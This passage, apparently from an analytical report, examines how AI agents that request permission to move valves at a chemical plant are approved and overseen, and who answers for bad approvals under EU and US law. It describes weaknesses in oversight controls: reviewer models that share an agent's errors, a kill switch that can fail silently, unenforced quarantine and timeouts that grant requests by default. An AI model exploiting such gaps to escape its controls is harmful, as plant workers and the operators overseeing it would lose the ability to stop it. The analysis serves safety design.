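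Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their controls on a simulation that took about 91 seconds, under a permission that expired after 60. Two weaker versions used the late result without checking it again. The stricter versions let the simulation finish but held the result until it passed a check against the current design. This delay is acceptable for a simulation result but not for a reactor that has lost cooling.

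Microsoft's default settings could easily cause such an interruption, since a single step in a longer job may take five minutes, which is as long as a permission lasts. The agent can't renew its permission early, because the software blocks a second elevation while one is active. If a step fails after retries, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order. This helps at the reactor only if the software still has permission to move the valves and each reversal is safe.

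Engineers can arrange the sequence so that the reactor has cooling after every step, by opening the second circuit before closing the first. The software should also start only if the time left on the permission is at least the longest the sequence took in tests. If the permission still runs out, the ordinary control loop or a tested playbook should take over. An operator who grants too short a permission creates the same problem, but can finish the job by hand.

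A permission may also remain after its expiry time. Microsoft's software removes expired permissions during a periodic check, but the draft doesn't specify how often the check must run. If the check stopped running, an agent could keep its permissions. The gateway should therefore compare the expiry time with the current time at every command.

### Criteria that outlive the equipment

Suppose maintenance staff replace the reactor's feed valve with one that passes 40 per cent more feed at the same opening, but nobody updates the criteria. They still let an agent open the valve five percentage points further. This added 45 kW of heat with the old valve but adds 63 kW with the new one, which is more than the 50 kW of spare cooling. The criteria therefore allow a request that used to be safe but is now dangerous.

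Management of change is a plant's procedure for reviewing a modification before making it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires a written procedure for processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals, except when the plant replaces a part with an equivalent one. The procedure must cover five points, which the table applies to the feed valve.

| What OSHA requires the plant to consider | Question about the approval criteria |
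|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Which criteria assume the old valve's flow? |
| Effect on safety and health | Could a request that passes now release more heat than the reactor can shed? |
| Changes to operating procedures | Which limits, labels and playbooks need new values? |
| Time period | If the valve is temporary, when do its criteria end? |
| Authorisation | Who approves the new criteria and puts them into use? |

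OSHA also requires a safety review before start-up if the modification is significant enough to change the plant's process safety information. Employers must certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. The rule doesn't mention approval criteria for AI agents, but a plant would do well to treat those criteria as operating procedures.

Even small changes may require new procedures. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* gives the example of replacing a steel valve with a brass one. It also warns that checklists for hazard analysis may miss the most recent changes. Predefined criteria are a kind of checklist, so they may miss them too.

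The Buncefield depot had installed the switch in July 2004 without a formal management of change process. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, that process would typically have considered how the new switch would affect testing. It might have revealed what the padlock was for.

Engineers can find the criteria a modification affects only if they have a record of what each criterion depends on. Wang, Liu and colleagues simulated gaps in such a record for engineering objects. When they hid 20 per cent of the links, software that treated those links as absent missed 38 per cent of the items a change affected. Software that marked uncertain links as unresolved missed none, but left people with more to check.

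When someone records work on a piece of equipment, a plant can also have software suspend every criterion that mentions it until an engineer reapproves the criterion. Operators' knowledge can also be out of date, which is why OSHA requires plants to inform and train affected staff before start-up. But an operator may notice that the reactor responds more strongly than it did last week.

### When the agent and its reviewer are similar models

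A reviewer model can make the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent misreads a work permit and concludes that the cooling line is free, a reviewer based on the same model may well misread it too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. Choosing the two best models available could therefore make their errors less independent than a plant's operators expect.

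A different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, another kind of AI judge, on scoring against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. The results don't establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or something else. Both studies show that shared errors are likely, but neither tested approvals in a plant, so it is unknown how common these errors would be at a reactor.

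Two models that rely on the same faulty gauge are not independent, even if they come from different developers. Giving the reviewer different information, such as sensor readings the agent can't alter, and setting fixed rules that neither model can override probably helps more than using a reviewer from another developer. A human operator doesn't share the models' training, but may rely on the same gauge and may adopt the agent's view after reading its explanation.

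### One slip or every matching request

An operator's mistake usually affects one request, but a bad criterion affects every matching request until someone finds it. If the company has copied the criterion to 12 reactors, it affects all 12.

Larger failures aren't necessarily worse, though. Suppose two plants each receive ten dangerous requests in a year. At the first, an operator has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. At the second, the software has a 10 per cent chance of using a wrong criterion and granting all ten, and otherwise refuses them all. The expected number of dangerous requests granted is one at both plants.

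| | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Average number missed in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of missing all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If a single bad approval could destroy the reactor, the software would be much safer here. If each bad approval spoils one batch, the average loss is the same, but the software's losses are clustered. The software may also do better than the table suggests, because engineers who trace the first bad approval to the criterion that caused it can prevent the other nine.

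The 10 per cent figures are illustrative, and people in the coding study missed far more. Operators' errors aren't independent when every shift uses the same misleading screen or stuck gauge. Because human errors can repeat too, the strongest argument against automated approval is that its errors may spread across many reactors before anyone notices the first.

### Finding and stopping a bad criterion

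Some limits should hold whatever the approver decides. Engineers can program the PLC to reject any command that would leave the calculated heat release above the available cooling. With the feed already up by 10 per cent, the PLC would then reject a command to cut the coolant. This protection is independent only if the agent can't change the PLC's program and the PLC doesn't rely on the same faulty sensor as the criteria. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could change the gauge's alarm settings, though there is no sign that this contributed to the accident.

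Before new criteria take effect, engineers can run them alongside the operator, who keeps making the real decisions. Such trials also reveal mistakes in the tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues at first got the expected result in only 28 of 40 cases, then in all 40 after correcting the rules, the expected answers and the checks. In another set, seven of 48 cases contained facts that didn't match the expected results.

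Trials should include combinations of requests. Twenty types of request make 190 possible pairs, which engineers could run on a simulator overnight. But they also make 1,140 groups of three, and the number grows quickly for larger groups, so the plant still needs to keep a running total of shared quantities such as spare cooling.

Once the criteria are in use, engineers can review a random sample of the requests the software has granted. Suppose they check 5 per cent and recognise half of the bad grants in the sample. Each bad grant then has a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing the faulty criterion. Engineers would have an even chance of finding the fault after 28 bad grants, and a 90 per cent chance after 91. That delay may be acceptable for small setpoint changes that happen dozens of times a day, but not for a permission granted once a month. Engineers should review every rare or high-risk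 grant, as well as the first grants under any new criterion.

When staff find a bad criterion, they need to withdraw it and every permission that depends on it. If each grant records which version of the criterion was used, software can find all the affected grants in seconds, including past ones whose effects need checking. Tracing every decision an operator made under the same mistaken belief is much harder, so automated failures can be easier to contain once someone has found them.

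But revocation can fail too. Microsoft's draft includes a kill switch, which stops an agent by calling a termination routine. If no routine is registered, or it doesn't finish within the time limit (five seconds by default), the agent keeps running and the software records the failure. The software then removes the agent from the kill switch's register anyway, so a second attempt might have no routine to call. The draft also describes a quarantine for misbehaving agents, but states that the reference software doesn't yet enforce it.

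A plant should be able to block the agent at the gateway without the agent's cooperation, and should test this regularly. Revoking a permission leaves the feed valve where the agent set it, so revocation should also alert the operator and, if the reactor is heating up, start the cooling playbook.

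## Who is accountable for an approval

After a bad approval, engineers look for the criterion or screen that needs fixing, while managers, insurers and courts look for someone to hold responsible for the loss. Supporters of human approval argue that automation leaves nobody accountable, because a company can't discipline software and a court can't fine it. Supporters of automated approval reply that the people who wrote the criteria can bear responsibility better than an operator who has a few minutes to decide at night.

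Both sides tend to use "responsible" to mean four different things. Suppose two gauges share a calibration error, so the operator approves extra cooling, which ruins the batch.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | The operator with two faulty gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whether the person's action contributed to the result | Yes, the approval opened the valve |
| Moral | Whether the person knew or should have known the risk, and could have acted differently | Probably none |
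| Employment | Whether the person did the job as the employer required | None, if the operator followed the procedure |
| Legal | Whom a statute, contract or court holds to account, sometimes without any fault | Usually the company rather than the operator |

A governance extension can be responsible for an approval only in the sense of causing it. When software approves a request, the other three kinds of responsibility still fall on people, but those people work further from the reactor and acted earlier. Whether anyone answers for the approval then depends on whether the company can identify those people.

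### What a click proves

A named approver has a reason to be careful beforehand and can explain the decision afterwards. Permits to work and ExxonMobil's advice-only oilfield agent both rely on this. Zheng and colleagues argue that a mistake by that agent produces a flawed recommendation that a reviewer can catch, so the human decision-maker remains accountable. Their argument is convincing when an engineer can check the recommendation before anyone installs equipment down a well.

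This argument is less convincing for a stream of permission prompts. In Anthropic's coding study, a log would show which tester approved each dangerous command, and so establish causal responsibility. But when 86 per cent of people in the same position make the same mistake, the position is probably at fault, and blaming each person won't prevent the next mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

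One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission found that the operators' errors had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, the procedures and the design of the control room.

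The law can treat a company and its safety driver very differently, as a more recent case shows. In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the immediate cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

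The case shows that a company can share in causing an accident while the person at the controls faces the criminal charge. The driver was partly at fault, so it doesn't show that operators should never be held accountable for automated systems. An operator whose PIN is recorded on a bad approval is in a similar position, although the driver was monitoring a car rather than approving requests.

Four questions help to separate real responsibility from a moral crumple zone:

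- Did the screen show the fact that mattered?
- Did the operator have time to check it?
- Could the operator refuse without being penalised for lost production?
- Was there a workable alternative to approving?

If the answer to all four is yes, the operator made a real decision and can fairly be held accountable for it. If most answers are no, the operator's approval mainly gives the company someone to blame, and the company may also have less reason to improve the approval screen.

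Shariff (2026) makes a related distinction in *The Authority Resolution Framework* between the authority a company documents and the authority people exercise. One way Shariff proposes to measure the gap is to compare official decision rights with decision logs. If a plant's procedure names the operator as approver, but the log shows 400 approvals in a month, no refusals and a typical response time of three seconds, the agent is in practice deciding for itself. Shariff has not yet tested the method.

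### The people behind the criteria

Under automated approval, the real approvers are arguably the people who choose and accept the criteria. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar shift as agents gain autonomy. Failures appear as unwanted actions when people supervise each step, but come more often from errors in design or specification when people only set goals and limits in advance. At the highest level of autonomy, accountability rests with the organisation that delegated its authority.

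Shariff goes further, arguing that agents move power to whoever controls their objectives and permission boundaries. An engineer who raises the software's limit from 5 to 20 percentage points may affect the reactor more than any operator on shift, without anyone in the control room knowing the engineer's name.

For this argument to work, a company needs four things:

- **A named owner** who accepts the remaining risk and has the power to withdraw a criterion. This may not be the engineer who wrote it.
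- **Versions**, so that an investigator can find the exact criteria in force when the software granted a request.
- **Test records** that state which recipes, equipment and combinations of requests the engineers tried, and which they didn't.
- **A sign-off** by someone other than the author before each version takes effect.

The Microsoft deployment described by Malik and colleagues has much of this. Changes must be reviewed, and each tool's policy file has an owner field and a version history. Conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month once the tool teams were in charge. But in the example file, the owner is a team's shared email address. A shared address is enough to get a rule fixed, but a plant that wants someone to answer for the rule also needs a named person, and a successor when that person leaves.

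Critics can reply that too many people shape the criteria. A process engineer supplies the heat balance, a control engineer writes the limit, a manager signs it and a technician later replaces the valve. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

Dividing the work explicitly helps. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, model providers should allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers should also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money and information. The code doesn't cover plants, but a plant could divide the work the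 same way. Senior management would oversee the criteria, a production manager would own them, control engineers would monitor how they perform, and someone independent would check the whole arrangement.

The last point matters because an owner can become a moral crumple zone too. If one manager owns 200 criteria and each needs two hours of review a year, the reviews take 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. A manager without that time will sign the criteria unread, which moves the rubber-stamping from control room staff to the manager.

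Responsibility can also move outside the company. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares giving the final say over an agent's actions to the model's supplier with giving it to the organisation that uses the agent. Wang prefers the organisation, because the supplier doesn't know the local circumstances or bear all the consequences, and calls the alternative "authority without consequence". Under this arrangement, suppliers would still test their models and withhold dangerous ones. For the reactor, this means the supplier's built-in safeguards can't replace the plant's own decision. Wang doesn't address who inside the organisation should be accountable, so the company still has to decide that.

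### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets its main safety duties for high-risk systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The company that runs a plant is normally the deployer.

Article 14 is about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

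- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This list doesn't require a person to approve each action beforehand. The same article requires prior confirmation by two people for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, so lawmakers included such a requirement where they wanted one. Software that approves requests can therefore comply if people can still step in. At a reactor, the last requirement on the list may be the hardest to meet, because stopping an agent halfway through a change of cooling circuit doesn't leave the process safe.

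The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which include giving oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs a manager's permission to refuse a request hardly has that authority, and one who faces an alarm flood alone arguably lacks the support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, tell workers before using it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

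*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't easily tell whether the night operator is still aware of automation bias after six quiet months.

Neither article applies to industrial systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both and removed machinery from their direct scope.

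| Where the AI is a safety component | How Articles 14 and 26 apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Both apply directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment that needs a third-party assessment | Both apply directly, though the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery that needs a third-party assessment | Neither applies directly; new machinery requirements must reflect Article 14 | By 2 August 2028 |

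A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date (systems for public authorities have a separate deadline). A supplier could therefore start selling an agent for pressure equipment in 2027 and keep selling the same model after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements. People will probably argue about which updates to an agent built on a language model count as significant changes.

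### Is the reactor's agent high-risk?

Chemical production isn't on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure, so the reactor's agent would most likely come under the Act through the rules on pressure equipment. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. One example is AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The reactor's agent resembles this example if its supplier sells it to prevent runaway reactions.

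It is less clear whether the amended text covers an agent sold only to save energy. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects such as performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can cut a reactor's coolant might therefore qualify even if its only purpose is to reduce the electricity bill.

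The independent trip at 95 °C could help keep the agent out of the high-risk class. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline isn't high-risk, partly because separate safety systems keep working. The comparison is imperfect because the pipeline tool doesn't move any valves. A company would also need legal advice on whether an agent it adds to an existing reactor counts as a component of the pressure equipment.

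Having a human make the decision doesn't reliably change a system's classification either. The Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, because the operator takes the action. But it includes one that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutdowns, even though a person may take the action there too. Dividing the work among several agents may not change the classification, since the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

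The Act could apply to the approver itself. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a governance extension with fixed rules is probably not an AI system in the legal sense. A reviewer model is an AI system, and it may have a safety function if its supplier intends it to block dangerous valve movements.

Article 25 matters particularly to integrators, the firms that connect agents to a plant's equipment. Whoever changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original supplier must then share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that connects a general-purpose agent to a reactor's protective functions could therefore become legally responsible for a system whose weaknesses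 it can't examine.

### Machinery and defective products

The EU's Machinery Regulation limits what anyone may approve, and it applies from 20 January 2027, well before its new AI requirements. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and the machine must not let operators or its own software change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. So if an agent on a packaging line asks to raise a robot arm's safe speed beyond those limits, neither a person nor a governance extension should be able to grant the request.

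The Regulation also requires machines to keep a record of interventions and new safety software versions for five years. For machines whose behaviour can evolve, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI that reflect the AI Act's design rules, including human oversight, and some of its rules on quality management, logs and incident reports. Manufacturers will therefore have to make oversight possible. But the Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26, so the duty to put a competent person in charge of oversight will have to come mainly from workplace law. Eurogip, a French occupational risk organisation, expects that manufacturers won't in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

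The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the Omnibus doesn't amend it. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A company that develops software for its own use can also count as a manufacturer, which could include a plant that builds its own governance extension.

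Two of its rules matter for approvals. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a defective agent proposes a dangerous valve movement and the operator approves it, the approval doesn't protect the supplier from a claim by an injured contractor. Under the second rule, a court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, which gives suppliers a strong reason to keep good logs.

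The Directive doesn't cover a lost batch, however, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Who pays for the batch depends on contracts and national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### What employers owe

Workplace law puts most of the responsibility on the employer, whoever approves the request. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Workers' own safety duties under the directive don't affect the principle that the employer is responsible.

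In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Employees must follow safety rules too, but the Act's civil penalties fall on employers. An employer can defend itself by arguing that an employee's misconduct was unpreventable, but it generally has to show that it had a suitable safety rule, communicated it, looked for violations and enforced it. A company would struggle to make this argument about an approval that went wrong if it had watched operators approve every request within three seconds for a year and done nothing.

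OSHA's process safety rule, which also requires the management of change procedure, requires employers to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical. The employer must begin the investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. The report must describe the factors that contributed to the incident. "The operator approved it" would be an incomplete description, because the screen, the workload and the criteria may also have contributed. The rule doesn't mention AI agents or specify who must approve their requests.

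### One lost batch, three approvals

Suppose the contractor at the reactor has finished and closed the permit. The plant is running a new recipe, which has reached a stage where a sudden increase in cooling makes the product solidify on the vessel wall. Opening the valve in small steps would be safe. Neither the approval screen nor the criteria include the recipe stage. At 02:10 the agent asks to open the valve from 40 to 60 per cent. The valve opens and the product solidifies. Nobody is hurt, but the company loses a batch worth €80,000.

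The valve moves the same way in all three versions below, but the approver differs. In the third, the platform uses HiveMQ's built-in default, which continues if no one answers within five minutes.

| | The operator approved | The criteria approved | A timeout approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record contains | The operator's PIN, 40 seconds of review, the exact command and a screen without the recipe stage | Version 7 of the criteria, every result satisfied, last tested before the new recipe | A request displayed at 02:10, no answer, a grant at 02:15 |
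| Operator answers for | Ignoring a recipe limit they knew about and had time to check | Nothing in the approval | Ignoring a request they saw and could have answered |
| Criteria owner answers for | Nothing in the approval | Leaving the criteria unchanged after learning of the recipe | Accepting "continue" as the default, if defaults are part of the job |
| Company answers for | The screen, training and workload | Introducing the recipe without a review of the criteria | Running the agent at night with an untested default |
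| Integrator answers for | Leaving out the recipe stage, if the contract required it | Connecting the criteria to the wrong data, which didn't happen here | Handing over the platform without setting a default |
| Supplier answers for | An agent that didn't work as promised | Software that misapplied the criteria, which didn't happen here | A default that contradicts its contract or documentation |

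The first version is the easiest to investigate badly, because the company may stop once it finds the operator's name in the record, even though the operator never saw the fact that mattered. The operator shares some responsibility if the handover notes explained the recipe's limit and the procedure told operators to check them, but not if nobody had mentioned the limit.

In the second version, the operator is not to blame for the approval, and investigators can trace it to the owner by the version number. The owner may reply that nobody told them about the new recipe. Investigators can then ask why the management of change procedure missed it, which is more useful to the plant than asking why someone approved a request.

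The third version comes closest to leaving nobody accountable, because nobody judged this request and perhaps nobody chose the default. The company is still accountable for what it installed, and it can try to recover part of the loss from the integrator or supplier. But contracts between businesses often cap such claims, so the company will probably bear most of the €80,000 loss in all three versions.

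Causal responsibility is smaller than it looks. Without any approval, the reactor would have tripped at about 02:25, and the company would probably have lost the batch anyway. The bad approval removed the chance to save the batch with smaller valve movements. If those movements had a 60 per cent chance of saving the batch, and nothing else could have saved it, the approval cost the company €48,000 on average.

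If the cooling water had injured a contractor instead of causing a production loss, workplace law would apply, and the contractor might have a claim against the supplier under the product liability rules. The three records would matter even more, because they would help a court judge whether the operator had any real opportunity to prevent the injury.

### What an approval record needs

Many companies would struggle to produce such records. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It asks for evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Wang's scheme for recording an agent's actions also includes the assumptions behind each action and its outcome. For the reactor, a full record could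 contain the following fields.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Request | The agent and its software version, the exact command, the stated reason and the time |
| Way of deciding | Person, criteria, reviewer model, standing approval or timeout |
| Person | Name, role and authority to refuse, or "none" |
| Basis | Plant readings at that moment, and the version, owner and sign-off of any criteria |
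| Display | A copy of what the person saw, including any warnings |
| Review | When the request appeared, when the person answered, and any trends or permits they opened |
| Workload | Alarms and other requests during the previous ten minutes |
| Limits | Permitted range, expiry time and conditions for cancelling |
| Outcome | What the equipment did, read from the plant and not from the agent |

The company should keep these records well beyond the six months the AI Act requires. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

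The gateway should automatically record how each request was decided, so that a timeout can never appear in the log as a human approval. A correct entry of "person" shows only that someone answered. The review and workload fields help establish whether that person actually decided. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds with the clearest approval screen, so a three-second answer to a similar screen suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody read it. An operator who has been watching the reactor for ten minutes may already know the answer.

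If a company punishes operators for short review times, they will soon learn to wait before clicking. Review times are more useful for finding screens and shifts where operators have stopped evaluating requests. If most approvals on the night shift take three seconds, the company should record those requests as human-approved but not count them as human-reviewed. It should also either reduce the number of such requests or use automated criteria with a named owner to decide them.
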